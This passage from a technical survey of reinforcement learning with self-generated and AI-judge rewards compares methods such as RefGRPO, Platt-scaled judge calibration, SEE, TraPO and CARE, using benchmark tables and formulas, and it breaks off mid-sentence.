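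Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for judging, it reached 54.5%, so training the judge accounts for most of the gain. Without swaps in response order, the judge came to pick whichever response appeared second, and the win rate was 54.0%.

The judge's reward is in effect a majority vote over judgements, and it has the same weakness as a vote over answers. A judge that always prefers the more flattering response is consistent, so this reward would never correct that preference. The results also don't measure correctness, because other AI models scored the responses and the tasks, such as summaries and stories, have no single right answer. Training lasted only a few dozen steps, far too few to show the late collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed.

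*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of self-agreement to include labels from earlier rounds. It trains only a judge, not a policy. The judge compares two responses eight times, voting −1 if it prefers the first response and +1 if it prefers the second. *ConsistRM* adds the mean of these votes to the mean of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum is the new pseudo-label. If the votes average −0.25 and the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25 and the label favours the second response. A judgement gets a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it contradicts it. A matching judgement gets another 0.1 if its written explanation resembles the others.

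The memory makes labels very hard to change. If all earlier labels for a pair were +1, even a unanimous vote the other way only brings the sum to zero, and the judge skips that pair for the round. This keeps noise from flipping correct labels, but it also makes wrong labels hard to fix. On balance the memory helped. Training with it raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks for judges from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 70.4% without the memory and 72.5% when training with human preference labels.

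Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human preferences to select the training data. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's judgements matched the human label, and kept those on which all eight were wrong. Distinguishing these two groups requires human labels.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled data alongside the model's own judgements. Its training batches mix problems with an answer key, sets of responses with a known preference order, and open-ended instructions. On the preference data, the model scores the responses, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs it orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. If the true order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, so the reward is $1/3$. On the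 open-ended instructions, the model scores its own eight responses, and each response's score is its reward. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge responses before it is trained on its own scores.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an AlpacaEval score of 44.8, compared with 42.2 for GRPO with a separately trained reward model and 41.6 for the untrained model. The effect on judging appears in RewardBench, a test of whether a judge prefers the better of two responses:

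| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Answer keys and self-scored instructions | 62.4 |
| Preferences and self-scored instructions | 84.7 |
| Preferences and answer keys | 85.2 |
| Separate reward model, preferences only | 83.6 |

The model became a good judge when it trained on preference labels, even if it also trained on rewards it gave itself. It remained a poor judge without those labels, and Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model can't teach itself to judge from its own scores alone. Their headline RewardBench score of 85.2, though, comes from a model trained without self-scored instructions. The AlpacaEval score of 44.8 comes from a second model, trained on all three kinds of training data, for which they don't report a RewardBench score.

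SERL and URPO, whose results seem to conflict on whether a judge can improve without labels, started from different models and used different tests. SERL started from Qwen3-8B, which had already been through instruction training and could presumably judge fairly well, while URPO started from a base model that did little better than chance on RewardBench. SERL's paper does not report its judge's accuracy against human labels.

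### Training a model to recognise its own errors

*Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether better self-judgement leads to better self-training. The task is to turn a question into an SQL database query. The model writes a query, receives the database's output, and then marks its own answer as correct or incorrect.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward the model for judging its own answers accurately. If the model writes a wrong query and correctly labels it wrong, the whole response gets a negative advantage, including the label, while training reinforces the label if the model writes a correct query and mistakenly labels it wrong. After Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained this way, with several attempts allowed per question, 44.4% of the answers it marked as wrong were correct.

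Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus of 0.1 to the reward when the model's mark matches the true outcome. Zhu calls this a calibration bonus, although the mark is yes or no, not a probability. The bonus applies for the first two-thirds of training and then drops to zero so that the rest of training can focus on the task.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even this small bonus produces full-sized advantages when every query in a group is wrong and the model admits only some of the errors. In mixed groups, correctness still dominates. Take one rollout of each kind:

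| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, marked correct | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Correct, marked wrong | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, marked wrong | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, marked correct | 0 | −1.09 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers marked wrong that were actually correct fell from 44.4% to 7.7%, and task accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.5%.

Zhu then removed the true outcomes and continued training for two passes through the data, with the model's own marks as the only reward. Only the tokens that solve the task received updates, not the marks themselves. This experiment used the 3-billion-parameter model with one attempt per question, and started from checkpoints at which performance was still rising:

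| Earlier training | Accuracy before self-reward | Accuracy after | Share of answers marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | 67.1% | 69.9% | About 83% |
| Without the bonus | 68.3% | 68.8% | Nearly 100% |

The model trained without the bonus soon marked almost all of its answers as correct. Its rewards were then nearly all 1, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. The model trained with the bonus kept rejecting some of its answers, and its accuracy ended close to the 70.2% that RefGRPO reached when it used the true outcomes throughout.

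In a separate test of fully trained models of the same size, when RefGRPO's models marked an answer as wrong, they were right at least 98.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% after ordinary training. But they caught only about 30% of their wrong answers, compared with 26% after ordinary training. The bonus mainly stopped the models from rejecting correct answers and did much less to stop them from accepting wrong ones.

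RefGRPO's bonus compares the model's marks with true outcomes, so the earlier phase needed a correct result for each of its 4,660 training problems. It therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to judge itself without labels. The model also saw the output of its query before marking the query, including any error message or empty table. A model checking its own mathematical reasoning doesn't have that kind of evidence.

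## Turning a judge's score into a probability

RefGRPO's marks are yes or no, but many judges can also give a numerical score, which can separate a doubtful answer from a clearly wrong one. A raw score of 0.9 rarely means that the response has a 90% chance of being correct. A two-parameter fit to some labelled responses can convert the scores to probabilities. The fit doesn't change how the judge ranks responses, so it helps training only if the algorithm uses the distances between scores.

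### Why a raw score isn't a probability

There are several ways to get a number from a language model acting as a judge. It can state its confidence in words, or answer the same question ten times so that the share of matching answers serves as the score. The cheapest way is to read the probabilities of the next token. If the options are A and B, and the model's raw outputs for the two letters are $l_A$ and $l_B$, the softmax function gives

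$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}}$$

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested all three methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right about half the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.47 with repeated answers and 0.45 with the softmax, mostly because it was very confident but often wrong. The most accurate of the 14 judges, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was right on 77% of pairs and still had a calibration error of 0.12.

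Newer judges can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Decision models are language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of such models in *TypedBench* and found that none was calibrated across all questions. Jev, a commercial model, was underconfident on most questions but overconfident about the intent behind suspicious prompts. A fixed rule such as "shrink every score towards 0.5" would therefore worsen some judges' calibration, and finding out which way a judge errs requires labels.

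The order of the options also affects the score. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping two answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs, depending on the model. For the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements, the average was 31%. But in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that swapping the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for five language models from 2026, after subtracting the verdicts that change when the same prompt is sent again. The advertising comparisons allow ties and concern matters of taste, which may explain part of the difference. All eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were still sensitive to order, even though they were prompted to ignore it.

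Reward models trained on human preferences have a different problem, which is that their scores have no fixed zero. Such a model gives each response a score $s$, and training fits only the difference between two responses to the same prompt:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 5 and 3 on one prompt give an 88% probability that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of −1 and −3 on another. If we applied $\sigma$ to each score separately, the worse response to the first prompt would get 0.95 and the better response to the second only 0.27.

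GRPO subtracts the group mean, so it can use these scores without knowing the constant. Converting the scores to probabilities does require dealing with the constant, because $\sigma$ is not linear. Wang and colleagues cancel it by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, so the result becomes the probability of beating that reference. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied $\sigma$ directly to the scores of a preference-trained model and got an average of 0.90, although only 47% of the responses were correct.

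### Three correction steps

Agnihotri and Kapoor's method, Reinforcement Learning from Calibrated Decision Rewards (RLCDR), turns a judge's output into a reward as follows:

1. Show the judge the problem and the response, ask whether the final answer is correct, and read the probabilities of the options "correct" and "incorrect".
2. Ask again with the options in the opposite order, and average the two probabilities of "correct" to get $p$.
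3. Compute the reward $r = \sigma(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p)+b)$, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds.

The third step is Platt scaling. The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from labelled responses, where $y_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The fit chooses the values that make those labels most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_i \big[y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

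Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\sum_i (y_i - r_i) = 0$, so the average corrected score equals the share of correct responses in the labelled set. That share was 36% for Agnihotri and Kapoor's 1,024 labelled responses. Doing the same for $a$ gives $\sum_i (y_i-r_i)\,\mathrm{logit}(p_i)=0$. Together, these conditions prevent the remaining errors from rising or falling steadily with the score, but the fit can still be wrong at particular scores.

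Suppose the judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.86 when it is the first option and 0.74 when it is the second. The average is 0.80, with odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.386. Agnihotri and Kapoor's fit has $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, so the corrected logit is $1.036 \times 1.386 - 0.556 = 0.880$, and the reward is $\sigma(0.880) = 0.71$.

Order averaging asks each question twice, with the two options swapped, and averages the scores so that neither option gains from its position. It also pulls scores towards 0.5. Suppose an unbiased judge would give 0.80, and a preference for the first option shifts the logit up by 2 in one order and down by 2 in the other. The two scores are then 0.97 and 0.35, and their average is 0.66. Platt scaling with a larger $a$ can undo this shrinkage on average, but not for each response separately.

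Neither averaging over orders nor Platt scaling removes other biases. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Averaging doesn't correct this because the tone is the same in both orders, and Platt scaling doesn't because its only input is the score.

Platt scaling's main advantage over more flexible fits is that its two parameters leave little room for overfitting. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several fits on the combined scores of multiple judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing step function, memorised the labelled examples when the judges produced few distinct scores. Temperature scaling has only the parameter $a$, so it can't correct a judge that is too generous at 0.5. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide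 to System 1 Models* (2026), a single Platt fit can't account for cases where the same score means different things for a coding question and a creative one.

### The ranking stays, the spacing changes

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted two judges on the same labels. One is a decision model, and the other reads the softmax of an ordinary language model. The fits turn raw scores into these rewards:

| Averaged score $p$ | Decision judge ($a=1.036$, $b=-0.556$) | Softmax judge ($a=0.718$, $b=-0.799$) |
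|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Both judges' scores were too high, the softmax judge's more so. A raw score of about 0.75 from the softmax judge corresponds to a 50% chance that the answer is correct.

The derivative of the reward with respect to the averaged score is

$$\frac{dr}{dp} = a\,\frac{r(1-r)}{p(1-p)}$$

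Every term in the fraction is positive, so when $a$ is above zero, a higher score always gives a higher reward. The fit therefore keeps the responses in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged. A negative $a$ would reverse the ranking, but the fit would produce one only if the judge tended to score wrong responses higher than correct ones.

Changing the spacing between rewards can affect training even when their order stays the same. Take three responses to one prompt with raw scores of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.76, so the middle response has a Dr. GRPO advantage of +0.04. After Platt scaling with the softmax judge's fit, the rewards are 0.92, 0.55 and 0.31, with a mean of 0.59. The middle response now has an advantage of −0.05, so training makes it less probable instead of more. The same happens in ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the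 sign. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed in tests that shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group has no effect in GRPO. Platt scaling can have an effect because it is nonlinear and changes the relative spacing of the rewards.

### Training with a calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model has 26.1 billion parameters. It consists of a Qwen3.8-27B backbone and a trained readout that turns the last hidden state into a probability for each option. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on 5,584 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, as *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does for another continuous reward.

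Only the reward differed between runs. The softmax judge used the same backbone, the same prompt, both option orders and its own Platt fit on the same labels. The random reward was a coin flip, which matters as a control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Reward | MATH500 | MATH500, at least one of four attempts correct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
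|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 85.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 85.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 | 88.4 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Decision judge | 76.8 | 88.4 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 89.2 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

The decision judge provided a useful signal. The policy trained on its rewards scored 4.0 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on random rewards, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 6.1. Its gain over the untrained model was larger on harder problems, at 2.6 points on levels 1 to 3 and 6.9 points on level 5, the hardest.

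The difference from the answer key was −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.75 to +1.5, so the result is compatible with a tie or a small disadvantage. Both policies' solutions also grew from an average of 837 tokens to about 1,050, while solutions in the other two runs barely changed in length. Because the answer key caused the same growth, longer solutions alone aren't a sign that the policy was exploiting the judge.

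### Why the gap to the softmax judge is unresolved

The decision judge's policy finished 1.3 points ahead of the softmax judge's, but the interval runs from −0.5 to +3.1. Halfway through training, the softmax judge's policy was ahead, at 74.8% against 73.9%. When Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the decision judge's halfway checkpoint again, it scored 74.85%, so evaluation noise alone could account for most of the difference. The intervals cover only variation between test problems, and each reward had a single training run, so another random seed could shift the result further.

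A judge that more reliably ranks correct answers above wrong ones could also help only in the 43% of groups that contained both. The other 57% were entirely right or entirely wrong, so they gave almost no signal under either judge. In many of the mixed groups, a weaker judge may also get the order right.

The comparison tests decision training. Both judges had a Platt fit and averaged over option orders, so even a clear win for the decision judge would not have shown that calibration helps. Testing calibration would require running the same judge with and without the third step, and Agnihotri and Kapoor report no such run. The effect might well be small for their judge, because with $a$ close to 1 the fit barely changes the distance between a confident yes and a confident no. For example, a correct response at 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.05 are 0.94 apart before the fit and 0.96 apart after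 it.

The judge has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, which complicates the comparison with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company FuturixAI built the judge, acknowledge that much of the gain may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. In the paper's summary, they describe the judge as calibrated with about a hundred labels, but the training runs used a calibration fitted to 1,024 labels. All the training was in mathematics. During training, the decision judge stayed better calibrated than the softmax judge on the policy's own answers, though the decision judge became overconfident in a separate run on hard problems.

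This makes the experiment good evidence that a judge can replace the answer key during training, at least for one small policy over 100 steps. It provides little evidence about self-generated rewards, because a 1.7-billion-parameter policy judging its own work would lack the larger model's knowledge, and a Platt fit can't add that knowledge.

### Giving every judge the same labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared judges on fixed responses, where calibration is easier to separate from ranking. They split each benchmark in half 20 times, fitted every judge on the same 100 labels from one half, and tested on the other. A third judge joined the comparison: Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The table shows Brier scores, which are comparable only within a row:

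| Benchmark | Preference-trained model | Softmax judge | Decision judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (is this response correct?) | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

PPE is closest to the task in training, because the judge sees one response at a time. On PPE, the decision judge and the softmax judge had almost the same calibration error after fitting, 0.058 and 0.059. The decision judge's advantage came from ranking responses better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.71 for each of the other two. More calibration labels couldn't reduce this difference, because Platt scaling doesn't change AUROC. With no calibration labels, the decision judge had a better Brier score on PPE than either of the others had with 1,600.

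The preference-trained model beat the decision judge on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 in all 20 splits. Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better response, a task much like the one it was trained on. It also beat the decision judge on the programming and graduate-level science parts of PPE. So the results don't support replacing reward models with decision models everywhere. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy with the preference model, so we can't infer from its wins on fixed pairs how well it would have worked as a reward.

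Judges calibrated on the same number of labels can also differ in their earlier training. To check whether the decision judge's advantage came only from a better readout, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained new readouts on the hidden states of both 27B models, using 1,600 labels for PPE. The base model improved to a Brier score of 0.198, but the decision model reached 0.177. The decision model's hidden states already contained the extra information, so its advantage must come at least partly from earlier training that the base model didn't have.

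### Training the policy to predict its own score

Instead of correcting a separate judge, one can train the policy to predict what that judge will say. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, do this for open-ended questions with a method called Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE). The policy writes an answer and then rates it from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rates the same answer without seeing the policy's ratings. If $s$ stands for the policy's five ratings and $j$ for the judge's, the reward is

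$$0.7\,q(j) + 0.3\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{MAE}(s,j)}{9}\right)^2$$

Here $q$ is the judge's average rating for the first three qualities, divided by 9. MAE is the average absolute difference over all five qualities. A response with missing or unreadable ratings gets −1.

In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model wrongly described the AK-47 as a rifle with its magazine behind the trigger. It rated its answer 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, while the judge, GPT-5.4, gave it 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The ratings differ by 3.4 on average, so the answer would earn a reward of 0.40. If the model had predicted the judge's ratings exactly, the same bad answer would have earned 0.59.

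After every ten GRPO steps, SEE adds a supervised phase. It takes a selection of recent responses, replaces the policy's ratings with the judge's, and trains the policy to produce the new ratings. It trains only on the rating tokens, which is meant to leave the answers unchanged. The selection is spread evenly across high, middling and low ratings, since middling ones would otherwise dominate. The two phases alternate for 15 cycles on 160 prompts.

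The results for Qwen3-4B-Base on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, are below. Agreement is the squared term in the reward, averaged over responses:

| Training | Answer quality | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.632 |
| GRPO phase only, about 5,000 prompts | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| SEE, 160 prompts | 0.704 | 0.731 |
| SEE without GRPO updates | 0.642 | 0.696 |
| SEE with supervised updates to the whole response | 0.652 | 0.674 |

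The untrained model could already predict the ratings fairly well from a few examples in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out an existing ability. Quality and agreement both fell when the supervised updates were not restricted to the ratings (last row), which supports the restriction. The three main methods ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the answers instead. Each method had only one training run.

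Training used more supervision than the count of 160 prompts suggests. Each of the 150 GRPO steps used 16 prompts with eight responses per prompt, for a total of 19,200 responses, and GPT-5.4 rated every response that had readable ratings. The judge's prompt also includes reference responses with human ratings when they are available.

Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement between the policy's predicted ratings and GPT-5.4's ratings, which is not directly connected to the probability of being correct. If GPT-5.4 overrates confident-sounding answers, a policy that learns to predict its ratings perfectly will overrate them too. Platt scaling on correctness labels would at least lower the scores if the judge were too generous on average. SEE also uses GPT-5.4's ratings throughout and never trains the policy on its own predictions alone, so its reward is not self-generated.

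### When better ranking is enough

Calibration makes no difference to a method that samples several responses and keeps only the best, because Platt scaling never changes which response scores highest. As noted earlier, it also makes no difference to ordinary GRPO when a group has only two distinct scores. If a judge whose fit has a positive $a$ ranks a wrong answer above a right one, calibration can shrink the gap between their advantages under Dr. GRPO but can't reverse it.

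The distances between scores matter when a group has three or more distinct scores, as in the example where the middle response changed sign. They also matter across prompts. Under Dr. GRPO, a prompt where the judge's scores differ by 0.8 has twice the influence of one where they differ by 0.4. This weighting makes sense if the scores are probabilities on a common scale. Otherwise, a prompt can get extra weight just because the judge tends to give extreme scores to that kind of problem.

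Training can be very slow when a judge ranks responses well but gives them nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training by exact gradient steps without GRPO's division. As the variance of the reward shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. A judge that gives every correct response 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49 has a perfect AUROC of 1. But if half the responses are correct, the variance of its scores is 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for the answer key, so the lower bound on training time is about 14 times as high. A Platt fit would help this judge a great deal by choosing a large $a$, which moves the two scores close to 1 and 0.

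When a judge can barely distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, calibration instead moves all scores towards the overall share of correct responses, which shrinks the advantages and slows training. This is appropriate because large updates based on such a judge would mostly be noise, but a calibrated reward can therefore look worse in a short run.

Rounding scores to 0 or 1 discards the distances between them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to refuse harmful requests. When they rounded the judge's probability, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when they didn't.

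The right transformation also depends on the training objective. Suppose we want the trained policy to match the starting policy's distribution over correct responses, so that each response's probability is multiplied by its chance $p$ of being correct. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each starting probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward, by the formula behind the sharpening theorem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues show that, with $\beta=1$, the reward must then be $\log p$. For two responses with $p$ of 0.8 and 0.4, this reward doubles the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's. Using $p$ as the reward multiplies that ratio by about 1.5, and using the logit multiplies it by 6, although all three rewards rank the responses identically.

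A calibrated probability is useful here because $\log p$ gives the intended weights only if $p$ is accurate. But the penalty also has to be large enough for the spacing between scores to affect the result. Agnihotri and Kapoor used $p$ as the reward with $\beta = 0.001$, which makes the factor in the example $e^{400}$. At the optimum, almost all of the probability would go to the highest-scoring responses, so only the ranking would matter. Their runs ended far from the optimum, after 100 steps, so the spacing could still affect how quickly each response gained or lost probability.

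## Reference data: how many labels, and on which outputs

Calibrating a reward requires some responses whose correctness is known, and most of the remedies that kept long training runs from collapsing also used labels. Some of these labels are answers to training problems, which the training program uses to reward the policy directly. Others mark sampled responses as correct or incorrect, which reveals a judge's mistakes before the policy trains on the judge's scores.

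In mathematics, labelling about a tenth of the problems has given results close to those from labelling all of them, although most of the improvement comes from the labelled problems. When labels are used to correct a judge, which responses are labelled can matter more than how many, because the judge's most damaging errors may be on responses that the policy rarely writes before this training.

### Which unlabelled problems to trust

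Simply mixing labelled and unlabelled problems helps very little. In *TraPO*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems gave an average of 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with a majority-vote reward gave 39.2%, and the best of three other self-generated rewards gave 40.0%.

TraPO instead uses the labelled problems to decide which unlabelled ones to trust:

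1. Train on the labelled problems alone for eight passes. In each pass, record the share of correct rollouts for every labelled problem and the share that match the majority answer for every unlabelled one.
2. List each problem's shares in order. This list is the problem's trajectory. Average the trajectories of the labelled problems.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each unlabelled trajectory and this average.
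4. Continue training on the labelled problems plus the unlabelled ones that are among the 10% most similar or have a similarity of at least 0.4. Add the selected trajectories to the average.

If $u_t$ is the unlabelled problem's share in pass $t$ and $l_t$ the labelled average, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_t u_t l_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t l_t^2}}$$

The idea is that a problem the policy is really learning should improve at the same time as the labelled ones, but vote shares can rise in the same way when the majority answer is wrong. If the labelled average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.6, an unlabelled problem with the same vote shares has a similarity of 1 whether its majority answer is right or wrong. A problem whose vote share stays at 0.9 has a similarity of 0.97, so the measure also hardly separates rising trajectories from flat ones.

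The threshold of 0.4 is also puzzling, because the rule as written would admit every problem when the labelled average is flat. With eight rollouts, the majority's share is at least 1/8, and any series of such shares has a similarity of at least 0.63 to a flat average. But the paper reports that lowering the threshold let in more bad pseudo-labels, so its code may compute the similarity differently.

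In practice, higher similarity did go with higher accuracy. Measured against the true answers, accuracy was over 40% higher on the 10% of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity than on the 10% with the lowest. The accompanying theorem is less convincing. One step in its proof bounds the chance of a wrong pseudo-label by one minus the average vote share, plus a term for sampling error, but the collapsed runs showed that the vote share can approach 100% on wrong answers.

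The table shows average accuracy in percent. The second row takes the best unsupervised result in each column:

| Training problems | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabelled | 38.3 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled (TraPO) | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled (TraPO) | 45.6 | 59.7 |
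| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

With 10% of the labels, TraPO scored higher on average than full supervision, by 0.1 points in mathematics and 2.4 points elsewhere. But full supervision scored higher on AIME 2024 (25.1% to 24.3%) and AMC (62.0% to 60.0%), and the two tied on a third benchmark. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that TraPO beats full supervision on all benchmarks.

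Matching full supervision is also easier here than it sounds. The first 4,000 labels raised the mathematics average by 24 points, and the next 41,000 added only 2.4. TraPO made up that difference with unlabelled problems. Repetition may matter too, since the paper notes that many passes over a small set can work better than a few passes over a large one, and it took the 45,000-label result from earlier work. The "10%" is relative to those 45,000 problems, while 25% of the 16,000 problems that TraPO trained on had labels.

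One test of TraPO used unlabelled problems from outside mathematics. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, it scored 41.0% in mathematics and 56.9% on the other benchmarks. Labelling all 2,000 problems gave 41.9% and 57.8%. None of the simple mixtures exceeded 38.6% in mathematics or 51.9% on the other benchmarks.

### Which problems to label

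TraPO picks its labelled problems at random. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues instead choose them during training, a setting they call Reinforcement Learning with Active Verifiable Rewards (RLAVR).

They based their choice of labels on the test described earlier, in which removing every wrong pseudo-label kept accuracy stable. They saw this pattern with three Qwen3 models and Phi-4-mini, and on logic puzzles.

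A correct pseudo-label gives exactly the same rewards as the answer key, so the remaining training was ordinary supervised training on the problems that the vote got right. The test is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the damage, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because it requires the true answer to every problem.

A label can't change the update if the majority was already right. To measure its value in other cases, Wang and colleagues define the corrective advantage gap as the distance between the group's advantages under the true answer, $A$, and under the pseudo-label, $\tilde A$:

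$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G}(A_i-\tilde A_i)^2}$$

For eight rollouts, the gap takes values such as these:

| Votes | Gap |
|---|---|
| Majority answer is right | 0 |
| Two votes for the wrong majority, no correct rollout | 2.83 |
| Two votes for the wrong majority, one correct rollout | 4.41 |
| Five votes for the wrong majority, three correct rollouts | 5.66 |

In the second row, the label only cancels a bad update, because no rollout is correct and every advantage under the answer key is zero. In the last row, the label reverses the update, because the two sets of advantages are exact opposites. Labels are therefore most useful where the correct answer is present but outvoted, as in the extinction window that Lin and colleagues described.

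Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the practical method, CARE, predicts it:

1. A small classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is right, using the policy's hidden states, the response lengths and the spread of answers. The prompts with the highest estimates keep their pseudo-labels. Their share is 25% for most models and 10% for the smallest.
2. For the other prompts, a second classifier estimates how many of the minority responses are correct, which gives an expected gap.
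3. The prompts with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch, receive true answers. CARE drops the rest from the update.
4. Both classifiers train on the new labels and on a store of earlier ones.

Training made two passes over 17,398 problems, so a 20% budget comes to about 7,000 label requests. If the two passes selected different problems, that would cover 40% of the set. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks:

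| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| None, majority vote | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20% at random, vote on the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| 20% with the largest true gap, vote on the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

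Labelling a random fifth of the problems was no better than labelling none, because the wrong votes on the other problems still went into the update. For every selection rule in the table except CARE's, training on the labelled fifth alone worked better than also training on pseudo-labels for the rest. Most of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from discarding doubtful problems. The pseudo-labels it keeps also help, since removing them lowered accuracy on all three Qwen models.

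On logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B averaged 9.4% with majority voting, 10.5% with random labels, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all labels.

After a short warm-up, CARE requests labels only for prompts that the first classifier has rejected, and both classifiers learn only from those labels. So if the first classifier confidently accepts a certain kind of wrong majority answer, no new label will correct that error directly.

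### Using labels to find the direction of correctness

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled problems to learn the directions in which the policy's hidden states tend to point for correct and incorrect rollouts. SpeCal measured how far the hidden states of different rollouts spread out, which can't identify the correct ones.

For each rollout, GeoMin takes the hidden state of the last token at every layer and scales it to length 1, so that only its direction $z$ remains. It models the directions of correct and incorrect rollouts with two von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are roughly bell curves on a sphere. Each has a mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, and its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot z}$. GeoMin then computes $d_k$, which measures how much better rollout $k$ fits the correct distribution than the incorrect one, summed over the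 layers that best separate correct from incorrect rollouts.

The score of an unlabelled problem is

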